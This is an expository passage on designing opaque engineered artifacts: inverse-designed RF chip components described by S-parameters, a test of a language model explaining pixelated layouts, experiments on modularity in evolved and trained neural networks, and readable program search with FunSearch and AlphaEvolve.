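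Replacing a whole design can be another way to change an artifact safely. Parnas wanted programs arranged so that a new decision would affect only one module. The NASA team could discard the whole antenna design because the specification was short and they could simulate and measure a replacement. Hornby, Globus and colleagues (2006) reported that laboratory results corresponded well with simulation, and thought the approach could work wherever fast and accurate simulators exist. The approach depends on a complete specification, since a new search may lose any useful property of the old antenna that the specification omits.

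### Scattering parameters

Radio-frequency integrated circuits, or RFICs, are chips that send and receive radio signals in phones, car radars and satellites. At 40 GHz a radio wave in air is only 7.5 mm long, so the shape of the metal on a chip strongly affects the signal. Engineers use this metal to build passive structures, which have no transistors and add no power to the signal. *End-to-End Neural Modeling of EM Response and Design Performance* (Mao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical power amplifier that uses these structures as matching networks at its input, between its stages and at its output. A matching network connects one block to the next and gives each the electrical load that suits it.

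The places where signals enter and leave a structure are its ports. Engineers describe what happens there with scattering parameters, or S-parameters. For a structure with two ports, a₁ and a₂ are the waves arriving at ports 1 and 2, and b₁ and b₂ are the waves leaving them:

b₁ = S₁₁a₁ + S₁₂a₂

b₂ = S₂₁a₁ + S₂₂a₂

S₁₁ describes the reflection at port 1, and S₂₁ describes the transmission from port 1 to port 2. Each is a complex number that represents both how much the wave shrinks and how far its cycle shifts. The square of its magnitude is the fraction of the power reflected or transmitted.

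Suppose a milliwatt arrives at port 1 and nothing arrives at port 2, and that S₁₁ has size 0.1 and S₂₁ has size 0.95. The structure reflects 0.01 milliwatts and passes 0.9025 milliwatts to port 2. The remaining 0.0875 milliwatts, nearly 9%, is lost, mostly as heat in the metal and the chip beneath it. The VSWR limits for the NASA antenna were equivalent to limits on the size of S₁₁.

A structure with more ports needs a larger table of numbers. The matching networks that Mao and colleagues studied have eight ports and therefore 64 S-parameters at each frequency. Ordinary metal structures transmit equally well in both directions, so S₁₂ equals S₂₁, which reduces the count to 36. The symmetry of the layouts reduces it to 20.

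For a linear structure, in which doubling the input doubles the output, the table of S-parameters fully describes how the structure behaves at its ports at a given frequency. An engineer can use the tables of two structures to calculate what they will do when connected, without knowing the shape of either. S-parameters are therefore a very good example of an interface.

### Princeton's method

Designers of radio-frequency chips usually work from a small set of known shapes. In the usual process, as described in the Princeton thesis *AI-Enabled Design of mm-Wave & Sub-THz Frequency Chips* (2025), the designer chooses a general architecture and an arrangement for each amplifying stage, then adjusts the active part until it works. The designer then matches the stages by repeatedly adjusting the passive structures. The process takes a few weeks to several months.

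Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton works in the opposite direction, using inverse design. The designer specifies the S-parameters, and the software looks for a metal pattern that produces them. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported designing multi-port structures of arbitrary shape in minutes, and combined them with transistor circuits to make complete broadband circuits. Karahan, Shao and Sengupta applied the same approach to antennas in *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, optimizing a surface divided into small cells that can form almost any antenna shape.

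The method needs a quick way to predict the behaviour of a pattern. Full electromagnetic simulation can take up to 20 minutes for one layout over all frequencies, according to Mao and colleagues, whose own neural network predicts the S-parameters of 121 layouts a second. *Survival of the Fastest* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes an open-source version of the whole procedure:

1. Generate 40,000 random patterns on a grid of 25 × 25 squares, each either metal or empty, with a port on every side.
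2. Simulate each pattern over a range of frequencies to obtain its S-parameters.
3. Train a neural network to predict the S-parameters from the pattern.
4. Run a genetic algorithm that breeds patterns and uses the network to score them against the S-parameters the user asked for.

The search then takes less than a minute. A grid of this size has 2⁶²⁵ possible patterns, or about 10¹⁸⁸, so the network was trained on almost none of them.

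A search that maximizes a network's prediction may find patterns for which that prediction is wrong, a risk that the NASA team did not face in the same form. The method in the thesis adds full simulations in the regions of greatest interest and rewards patterns on which several networks agree, but neither step guarantees a correct prediction. Firmer evidence comes from the chips that the Princeton group has built with its methods and measured.

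The finished patterns look like QR codes. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* quotes Sengupta as saying, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

### USC's method

Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California (USC) do not use a neural network. Gruet (2026) describes their algorithm in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, an article from the university. The algorithm divides the space for a component into a three-dimensional grid of tiny pixels, on up to seven layers of metal. It starts with a simple shape that people can read, such as a spiral, then adds or removes metal at random. After each change, it runs a full simulation and keeps the change only if the circuit performs better.

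The procedure has no rule that preserves the spiral or penalizes changes that make the shape harder to read, so the familiar structure can disappear one pixel at a time. The algorithm does require every layout to be one that existing foundries can make, and Tower Semiconductor has manufactured the chips using its standard processes.

Chenna told Gruet that machine learning would not work for designs this complex, because generating the training data would take several decades. He put the number of possible layouts for a single component at 10³²⁴. Earlier work, including Princeton's, had used a single layer of metal, and he credited the extra layers in his designs for much of their gain in performance and size. The extra layers also slow the search. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) describes repeated full simulation as an obstacle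 to optimizing multi-layer structures, and Chenna's designs take days, while Princeton's take minutes. But his search tests each change by simulation, so it cannot exploit a neural network's mistakes.

The results include power amplifiers with more than 30% efficiency at the frequencies used for car radar. A paper on them won a best-paper award at a 2025 conference on RFICs. Chenna said that "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work". Hashemi, who has designed RFICs for nearly 30 years, said he could not explain it either.

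### How much of a pattern people can explain

These statements need some qualification, because the physics of metal on a chip is well known and the simulator calculates the fields accurately enough for the chips to work. But the designers lack a shorter explanation of what each part of the pattern does, which an engineer could use to predict the effect of a change.

Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, tested whether a language model could supply such an account. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a pattern as rows of text characters, along with measurements of a few simple shapes, but no calculator, code or simulator. It had to describe the pattern as an equivalent circuit, a diagram of ordinary components that should behave the same way.

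In all 22 patterns, the model identified which pieces of metal were connected. In one matching network, it grouped the squares by function and described them in terms an engineer can check, as a ladder of components that lowers the impedance in steps, followed by an inductor.

The model's numerical predictions were less reliable. Zhou and Sengupta measured the distance between the predicted and simulated reflection, which can be at most 2 for passive structures. Across eight patterns designed by a genetic algorithm, the average error was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for a guess of 50 ohms at every frequency. The model tended to place features too low in frequency, and it misjudged the intended frequency of all five 40 GHz designs. Most of the error came from the circuits it proposed, and less came from its arithmetic.

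A second experiment tested whether these descriptions were useful. The model received seven designs that failed their specifications. It could change at most twelve of the 324 squares in each, with five full simulations to check its work. It improved all seven designs and brought five within specification. A flawed explanation seems to be enough for small repairs if a simulator can catch the mistakes. But the patterns in these experiments had only one layer, so the results may not carry over to Chenna's seven layers.

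### An opaque component with measured ports

At 40 GHz, one of Zhou and Sengupta's matching networks has an impedance of 2.2 + 6.2j ohms at one port when the other port is connected to 50 ohms. Impedance is the ratio of voltage to current, and j marks the part that is a quarter-cycle out of step. This description has the form of a Meyer contract, with the 50-ohm connection as the precondition.

The engineer who designs the neighbouring transistor stage needs the component's S-parameters, not its metal pattern. If measurements of a chip do not match those values with the right load attached, the metal is at fault. An opaque component like this can be replaced by a conventional one with the same S-parameters, and the rest of the amplifier should work as before.

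The boundary can also be physical. *Top-Metal-Only RFIC Retargeting* describes a way to adapt a chip to new specifications by redesigning only the top layer of metal, leaving the lower layers, which contain the transistors and tuning elements, unchanged. This is meant to avoid the cost of a full set of manufacturing masks and a long wait for the foundry, but it also limits how much of the chip a reviewer has to reconsider.

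### When structures and circuits are designed together

The boundary is less useful when nobody has chosen what each side should do, and Princeton's work since 2025 has moved in this direction. In *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025), a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) chooses the circuit's arrangement and component values. Inverse design then produces the metal structures that join the parts. The paper's reason is that circuits and electromagnetic structures are "strongly coupled", so designing them separately can miss good combinations. A related conference paper, *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs*, demonstrated power amplifiers for 30 to 120 GHz.

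The metal structures in these amplifiers still have ports, and engineers can simulate each structure alone, though a person has specified only the amplifier as a whole. S-parameters describe how a structure behaves, but a reviewer needs a specification for that structure to judge whether the behavior is correct. Without one, a reviewer who finds an odd value at a port between two stages may be unable to tell a clever compromise from an error.

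One example is Chenna's low-noise amplifier, which strengthens faint incoming signals in frequency bands for 5G and 6G. According to Gruet, each stage looks wrong by textbook standards, but together the stages perform better than conventional designs. A reviewer who judged each stage separately by those standards would reject a working amplifier.

The tools that predict performance are also starting to bypass the interface. Traditionally, one program simulates the metal and passes its S-parameters to another, which calculates how the structure performs in its circuit. Mao and colleagues found that this second step is extremely sensitive to errors in the S-parameters. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. When the S-parameters had an R² of about 0.9984, the calculated performance had an R² below zero.

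They replaced both programs with neural networks trained together. The first network passes the second its predicted S-parameters and a set of extra numbers that serve only to help the second predict performance. This made the predictions much more robust, with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.97 for circuit performance in the larger model. However, the extra numbers have no physical definition, and an engineer cannot measure them on a chip. Unlike the conventional program, the second network therefore can't work from measured S-parameters alone.

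### What measurements at the ports can miss

Measurements of a chip cover only the conditions tested, and its behavior varies with the manufacturing process, supply voltage and temperature. *End-to-End AI and Transfer Learning-Based Power Amplifier Synthesis* criticizes most AI-based methods for high-frequency circuits because they "still target a single design point" or need computationally demanding simulations of many conditions. It proposes models that learn the effects of these variations from less data, and reports a working 30 GHz amplifier designed that way.

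There is also evidence that strange shapes need not be fragile. The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* lists tolerance of small manufacturing variations among the advantages of its inverse-designed microwave devices. Unlike Thompson's circuit, metal has no feedback loops of its own, and a modest change in its dimensions often just shifts its response to a slightly different frequency. A narrow filter might still fail after such a shift, so designers have to test for it.

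Another limit is that Mao and colleagues tested their networks only between 10 and 60 GHz, on the grounds that an RFIC has a known operating range. This is reasonable for predicting an amplifier's performance within that range. But transistors can also amplify at frequencies outside it, where an unsuitable load can make the amplifier oscillate. A specification that covers only the operating range would not reveal that risk.

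A shape's behaviour also depends on its surroundings. Zhou and Sengupta simulated the simple shapes in their reference table above a narrow strip of grounded metal, while the full patterns sat above a complete sheet. This difference made the losses in the table 1.4 to 2 times too high, even though the shapes were the same. S-parameters obtained from a structure on its own can likewise become wrong when an engineer places other metal close by, because the fields around the two structures interact without passing through any port. Designers know about this problem and can simulate the neighbours together, but they then lose some of the benefit of treating them separately.

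S-parameters also apply only to linear behavior. Reviewers can safely treat metal as linear at ordinary power levels, but not the transistors of a power amplifier driven hard. When an optimizer designs metal and transistors together, the reviewer needs measurements of the finished amplifier at the power levels and with the signals it will handle in use.

### The designers on human oversight

In Princeton's announcement of the 2024 work, which SciTechDaily reprinted, Sengupta said that the AI can produce faulty arrangements and that human designers still have to correct them. He presented the tools as a way to make designers more productive. He also said that the next step was to link several structures and eventually to design entire wireless chips.

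Hashemi expects a larger change. He told Gruet that eventually "far fewer human designers would be needed", and Chenna thought that those who remained would spend their time exploring possible designs instead of drawing circuits.

Measurements at the ports can show that a chip misses its specification, but not which piece of metal to change. Zhou and Sengupta wrote that there is no established method for finding the cause when a pixelated structure performs differently after manufacture. A team can run the search again, as NASA did, but a second search may repeat the failure if the simulator left out whatever caused it.

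## Evolved and trained networks under pressure to form modules

None of the searches described so far rewarded a design for having separate parts. Other researchers have changed the pressure on an optimizer and measured whether modules appeared. Much of this work began in biology, where researchers wanted to know why simulated evolution usually produced tangled networks when brains and gene networks are fairly modular. The networks in these experiments consist of simple nodes joined by links, and most are small enough to draw on a page.

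### The modularity score

A drawing is a poor guide to whether a network is modular, because there are many ways to lay out the same links. Researchers use a modularity score, Q, which compares the links inside groups of nodes with the number that chance would give. For a network with m links,

Q = Σ [ l/m − (d/2m)² ]

where the sum runs over the groups. For each group, l is the number of links with both ends inside it, and d is the number of link ends attached to its nodes. The term l/m is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The term (d/2m)² is the share that would fall there, on average, if someone cut every link in half and rejoined the ends at random.

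A network of two triangles joined by one link has 7 links and 14 link ends. Each triangle has 3 links inside it and 7 link ends, because two of its corners have two links and the third has three. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.429 − 0.25 = 0.179, and Q is about 0.36 when each triangle is its own group. Q falls to about 0.12 if one of the two joined corners moves to the other triangle's group, and to 0 if all six nodes are in one group. To score a network, a program searches for the grouping with the highest Q.

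The maximum Q depends on the number of groups. It is 0.5 for two equal groups and 0.8 for five, so a Q of 0.4 is high for a network with two groups but middling for one with five. Q is also calculated only from the links, so it doesn't measure what each group does.

### Goals that change but share sub-goals

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) used a standard evolutionary algorithm but changed the goal repeatedly during the run. Each goal combined the same sub-goals in a different way. For example, their logic circuits had to compute (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w) at some times and (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w) at others, where XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

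They also introduced the "retina" task, which later studies adopted. The network's eight inputs represent the pixels of a retina, and certain patterns on the left or right half count as objects. One goal is to report whether both sides contain an object, and the other is to report whether either side does. Switching between such goals produced modular networks that adapted quickly to each change. With a fixed goal, evolution produced non-modular networks that were slower to adapt.

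A small example shows why switching goals favors modules. Suppose a network has one node that detects objects on the left and another that detects objects on the right. Each outputs +1 for an object and −1 for none. A final node that adds the two outputs and subtracts 1 has a positive total only if both sides contain an object. If it adds 1 instead, the total is positive when either side does. The network can therefore switch goals by changing one number. A network that mixes the two sides may need changes in many places, so it is at a disadvantage each time the goal switches. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later built a model simple enough to solve exactly and used it to explain why changing goals can also make evolution much faster (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

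Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that the method had a strong effect only when the goals changed often enough. Frequent change is not always enough. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated hosts and parasites whose targets kept alternating. Modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters, or when only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest. In engineering, someone also has to know the sub-goals in advance to write a series of goals that share them.

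### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues tested whether penalizing connections was enough to produce modularity in an unchanging environment. Neuroscientists had long suspected a similar cause, since nerve fibres take up space and use energy.

The networks evolved on the retina task, with the goal fixed at "both sides". Each network had at most 23 nodes, including the inputs, and 106 possible connections. One set of runs selected networks only for the percentage of the 256 possible patterns that they classified correctly. The other set also selected for a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all the connections. The algorithm considered this cost in only a quarter of its comparisons, to keep performance the more important objective. Each set had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks in each generation.

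| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a perfect detector node for each side | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

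The adaptation figures come from extra runs that began with perfect networks. To collect 50 perfect networks for the "both" goal, Clune and colleagues needed 110 runs with the connection cost and 320 without it.

Clune and colleagues suggested that the extra constraint improved performance because networks with fewer connections have fewer numbers to tune, and because a mutation does less damage when its effects stay within one part. They also searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. Perfect networks existed throughout this range, so selection for performance alone would not favour the modular ones. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, however, lower cost was associated with higher modularity. The retina task needs almost no information to pass between left and right until the last step, so a network can lower its connection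 cost by leaving out links between the two sides.

Several controls support this explanation. Counting the links instead of measuring their lengths gave much the same result, but using a random number as the second objective did not. When mutations were ten times as likely to remove links as to add them, the networks became neither sparser nor more modular. Another research group, which had read a preprint of the paper, found that a connection cost also produced modularity when it optimized computer chip architectures.

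In 44% of the runs with a connection cost, the most modular split did not separate left from right. The connection cost also raised Q on a task with no natural parts, in which the network had to report whether any four pixels were on. A reviewer therefore can't infer from a high Q that the groups match any division of the problem.

The retina task is also a favourable case, because it splits in one obvious place. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) used it alongside a robot locomotion task, where it was unclear which division would work best or whether the robot needed one. Most engineering problems are probably more like the locomotion task.

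### How mutation affects the result

Thompson had noted that nothing in his encoding favoured modules. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that the way a search makes changes can matter as much as the goal. In many simulations, a mutation adds a random number to a link's strength, but this rarely produced modules. Multiplying the strength by a random number did produce them when the goal had separable parts. Adding noise to a link with zero strength brings it back, while multiplying a very weak link by a moderate number leaves it very weak, so useless links tend to have little effect.

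Some influences increase modularity only by strengthening other causes. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* reports simulations in which gene networks evolved to produce one pattern of gene activity for 2,000 generations, and then two patterns for another 8,000. Requiring a second pattern raised modularity, and raised it more when the networks were sparse or when random disturbances altered their starting states. An engineer who copies one condition from a successful experiment may therefore see no increase in modularity, because that condition's effect depended on the others.

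### How far trained networks cluster

Modern neural networks are much larger, and people usually train them instead of evolving them. Training adjusts the strengths of the links, called weights, in many small steps to reduce the network's error. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) asked whether ordinary training produces groups of neurons with strong links within each group and weak links between groups.

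Their measure was the normalized cut, or n-cut. For each group, they divided the total weight of the links leaving it by the total weight of all the link ends in it, then added up the results. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. If every link has a weight of 1, the two triangles have an n-cut of 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Filan and colleagues divided each network into twelve groups, so the maximum n-cut was 12. Untrained networks for recognizing handwritten digits scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

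Training usually lowered the n-cut. But a network with a few large weights and many small ones can form groups by chance, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the network again. Six image classifiers trained on ImageNet were more clusterable than at least 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. Smaller networks gave mixed results. Clustering beyond chance was most common after dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, or pruning, which deletes small weights.

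They also tried tasks with obviously separate parts. One set of images showed two narrow digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. In the comparison set, the two digits were always the same, and the network only had to name that digit. Networks trained on the sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, but their n-cuts were no lower. Task structure had an effect, but a much weaker one than in the evolved retina networks.

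Being more clusterable than chance is a low standard for a network that people want to review one group at a time. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) divided a layer of an image classifier into two groups and found that about 60% of the squared weight stayed inside the groups, compared with the 50% expected from a random division. The other 40% or so crossed between the groups.

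Neurons can also be grouped in more than one reasonable way. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped them either by how they respond to inputs or by how they affect outputs, and the two methods produced largely different groups.

### Penalties on long connections

The connection cost carries over to training fairly directly. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, pointed out that ordinary training has no preference about where a neuron sits within its layer, whereas a brain has to pay for distance. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each neuron a position in space and minimizes

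prediction error + λ × Σ (length of link × size of its weight)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. (A similar term covers the constants that each neuron adds to its inputs.) Small adjustments to the weights can leave a neuron stuck far from its partners, so every so often the program also swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens the wiring.

One network was trained to compute two formulas at once, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. The formulas share no inputs, and the network split into two separate halves, one for each. Another network was trained to add whole numbers modulo 59, that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. It had three distinct branches.

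The three branches were much less independent than they looked. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the branches work together in something like a majority vote. A person could describe each branch separately, but could not judge the network by testing the branches one at a time. Adding noise of only about a millionth to the starting weights also produced noticeably different wiring, so a reviewer who had understood one copy would have to start almost from scratch on the next.

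### Separate wiring and separate functions

The voting branches show why researchers distinguish two kinds of modularity. A network is structurally modular if it has groups with many links inside and few between them, and functionally modular if the groups do distinct jobs. The two already differed in Clune and colleagues' results, where 56% of runs had left and right inputs in separate groups but only 39% had a perfect detector for each side.

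Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, designed a task to measure the gap. Their network had two modules of 25 neurons, and each module saw a different handwritten digit. The required answer was one digit or the other, depending on whether both were odd or even. Each module could in principle recognize its own digit and send the other a single bit, for odd or even. The experimenters controlled p, the fraction of possible links between the modules that were present. In this network,

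Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p)

which rises to 0.5 as p falls to zero.

Three measures of specialization gave similar results. The first used a small extra network trained to read each digit from a module's activity. The second tested which digit the network handled worse when a module was switched off. The third tested how much a module's activity changed when only the other module's digit changed. Even with Q above 0.4, the modules were only weakly specialized.

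An earlier version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), used modules of 100 neurons and slightly different measures. Two of its three measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible links between modules were present. Even 1% is 100 links in each direction, and the task requires only one bit. Training does not favor keeping the modules' work separate if the links between them have much more capacity than the task needs.

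Béna and Goodman found that specialization was stronger under these conditions:

- the two digits varied independently, so that knowing one gave little information about the other
- each module received only its own digit
- neurons and connections were scarce
- both modules fed into a common output

This helps reconcile their results with the retina experiments, which used tiny networks and penalized every connection. Specialization also fell as soon as well-connected modules exchanged information, so the same module could look specialized at one step and not at the next.

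These were toy networks with two modules chosen in advance, and Béna and Goodman acknowledged that Q may not be the best measure of structure. Their method would also miss a function that was distinct but spread across both modules. Still, separate wiring was not enough to separate the functions, even though the task was about as easy to divide as a task can be. Software has a similar problem when its files look separate but depend on each other.

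### Training for separate functions

Golechha and colleagues tested the same idea on larger networks. They divided layers into four equal groups and rewarded the network for keeping weight inside them. A small network that did modular addition became almost completely separable and still solved the task. They then ran image classifiers and language models with only one group switched on, or only one switched off.

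In the image classifier, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks. But the groups in a network trained without the reward for separation specialized just as much. In the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, a single group usually could not handle an example alone, with or without the reward. The reward did shrink the image classifier's circuits (the sets of connections responsible for particular outputs), which leaves people less to search through when they study it.

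Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, rewarded a network for using its modules separately rather than for wiring them separately. They divided a layer of 512 neurons into four modules, and only the module that responds most strongly to an image stays on. One term in the training objective favours a clear winner for each image, and another favours equal use of the modules across many images. Neither term uses the image's label.

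They measured how much the choice of module reveals about an image's class. With four modules, the score can range from 0 to about 1.39. An ordinary network scored 0.04, and one trained with Golechha and colleagues' reward scored 0.05. The competing modules scored 0.65, and some came to handle recognizable categories such as dogs or vehicles.

Whether the modules do separate work is less certain. Rossigneux and Haroun switched off each module and compared the loss of accuracy on the classes it usually handled with the loss on the rest. In the layer used for their main comparison, accuracy fell by 22.4 percentage points on a module's own classes and 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0. An ordinary network cut into four blocks had a gap of 10.6. The next layer gave better evidence, with a gap of 18.2 points for the modules and 6.8 for the ordinary network's blocks. Even there, switching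 off a module reduced accuracy on other modules' classes by 9.2 points.

Another, more encouraging control kept the competition terms but left all four modules on during training. These modules still responded to different classes but performed poorly alone, whereas modules that had to work alone in training could also work alone afterwards. This suggests that anyone who wants to test parts separately should make them work separately during optimization.

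### Performance costs and network size

In the retina experiments, modularity came with better performance, but trained networks usually lost some accuracy when they were made modular. Liu and colleagues' digit classifier dropped from 98.5% to 98.0% accuracy, although their error on one formula grew about elevenfold from a very small value. The accuracy of Rossigneux and Haroun's main network on a hundred classes of photographs fell from 58.8% to 57.8%, and to 56.8% with sixteen modules. On two standard architectures, their method changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.8 points. Béna and Goodman's network became less accurate as they removed links between its modules.

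Modules can improve performance when they suit the task. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* that modular networks have outperformed non-modular ones on problems from answering questions about images to controlling robots. It is still unclear how much the designer has to know about the task beforehand. *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization and Training Efficiency?* studies this question on simple tasks whose structure is known.

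Most of these systems are very small by current standards. Liu and colleagues could run each experiment within two hours on an Apple M1 processor. Rossigneux and Haroun's main network has about 1.7 million weights, and they divided at most three layers of any network. The largest model was a version of Gemma, a language model with about a billion weights, which Golechha and colleagues trained further on chemistry problems. Its groups hardly specialized by type of problem, and it performed worse than the version trained without the reward for separation.

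## Searching for programs and circuit forms that people can read

An engineer can choose an encoding in which most candidates are easy to read, instead of rewarding modules. The USC search for radio-chip components allowed almost any pattern of metal pixels, and its designers could not explain the designs it selected. A search that can produce only short programs, or only circuits that follow a known construction rule, has fewer designs to choose from, but people know in advance what kind of design they will get.

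### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for a program that builds a solution rather than for the solution itself. Their main test was the cap set problem, the problem of finding the largest cap set for strings of n digits. A cap set is a collection of strings, with each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to all zeros. Strings are added digit by digit, keeping only the remainder after division by 3.

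The researchers wrote a fixed skeleton that starts with an empty collection and repeatedly adds the highest-priority string that doesn't break the rule. The search changes only the function that sets the priorities. If n is 2 and every string has the same priority, the skeleton can take the strings in numerical order. It accepts 00 and 01, rejects 02 (because 00 + 01 + 02 = 00), accepts 10 and 11, and rejects the rest, which leaves four strings, the maximum for n = 2. For n = 8 there are 6,561 strings, and the order matters a great deal. The largest cap set anyone had found for n = 8 contained 496 strings.

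FunSearch repeats these steps:

1. Pick two earlier priority functions from a database, favouring high scores and, among functions with identical scores, shorter code.
2. Ask a language model to write a further version.
3. Run the skeleton with the new function and score it by the size of the cap set.
4. Discard the function if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise store it.

The skeleton checks the rule before adding each string, so a bad priority function produces a small cap set but never an invalid one. After about a million samples per experiment, four of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 strings for n = 8.

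### What mathematicians learned from reading the programs

A list of 512 strings would have set the same record, but people reading the program could also see that its priorities depended on whether the same digit appeared at matching positions from the start and the end of the string. Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified the code by hand into an explicit construction that needs no search. This construction shares some properties with the Hill cap, an older construction that gives the largest possible cap set for n = 6.

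Reading a second program was more productive. Mathematicians also want to know how fast the size of the largest cap set grows with n. For large n, the size is roughly Cⁿ, where C is a constant that is at most 2.756. Earlier work had shown that C is at least 2.2180. One way to raise this lower bound is to find an "admissible set", a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found one that raised the bound to 2.2184.

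The code for that set handled its 12 positions in four groups of three. The researchers checked the set and found that rotating the positions within any group left the set unchanged. They then told FunSearch to look only for sets with this kind of symmetry. This made the search space much smaller, so FunSearch could handle longer strings, and the bound rose to 2.2202. The total improvement was about five times the first improvement. The last set contains 237,984 strings, but the program that generates it is only a few lines long.

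This is good but fairly specific evidence that a readable encoding can help people. The researchers noticed a regularity and used it, but they didn't learn from the code why symmetric sets should be large. They thought FunSearch tended to find symmetric sets, even though they are rare, because they take less code to describe. A readable encoding would not help in the same way with a problem whose best solutions are irregular.

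FunSearch also produced rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. The usual "best fit" rule puts each item in the fullest bin that can hold it. The evolved rules do this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin that will have more room left, which avoids small gaps that nothing will ever fill. In one test with 100,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit. The researchers themselves added the helpful comments in the published example.

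### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's larger successor to FunSearch. A user marks the blocks of a program that the system may change and supplies code that scores the result. The system gives language models earlier programs with their scores, and the models propose edits. It then runs each edited program and keeps promising ones for later rounds. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any language. A user who wants simple code can have a language model grade simplicity and add the grade to the scores. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions measuring program length and complexity for a different purpose, to help keep the stored programs varied.

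One result was a rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory while it still has idle processors can't accept more jobs, so those processors go to waste. The evolved rule gives each machine the score

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB:

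| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 processors, 40 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |
| 20 processors, 40 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The rule ranks the third machine first, and an engineer can see why from the formula. The last two terms are smallest when c equals m, so the rule avoids using up one resource and leaving some of the other unusable. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of free capacity, which is the opposite of best fit. The names in the published code are slightly misleading, since it calls c the "residual" although c is the share the job would use, not what would remain.

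People can't tell from the formula why these preferences suit Google's jobs, so the team relied on simulations of past workloads, a test on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and measurements after deployment. Those measurements showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, said the rule had been in production for over a year.

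The rule is also limited to helping rank the machines that Borg has already found able to run a job. A poor rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine that is unable to run it. Novikov and colleagues chose the evolved code over a deep reinforcement learning system because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. This is a rare case in which the readable option performed no worse, at least against the one alternative they mention.

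### A change in the chip designers' own language

Google also used AlphaEvolve on an arithmetic circuit in its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for AI calculations. The circuit was written in Verilog, the standard language engineers use to describe digital hardware, and experts had already optimized it heavily. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. The new version had to be verified to do the same job as the original, and the TPU's designers confirmed it was correct before Google included it in an upcoming chip.

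The tools that turn Verilog into gates independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the benefit to the designers was an early suggestion in a form they could check in the usual way. AlphaEvolve also edited compiler-generated code, which is meant for debugging rather than for people to edit, and made a component of AI models called FlashAttention 32% faster. The system tested each change on random inputs, and human experts then had to confirm that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

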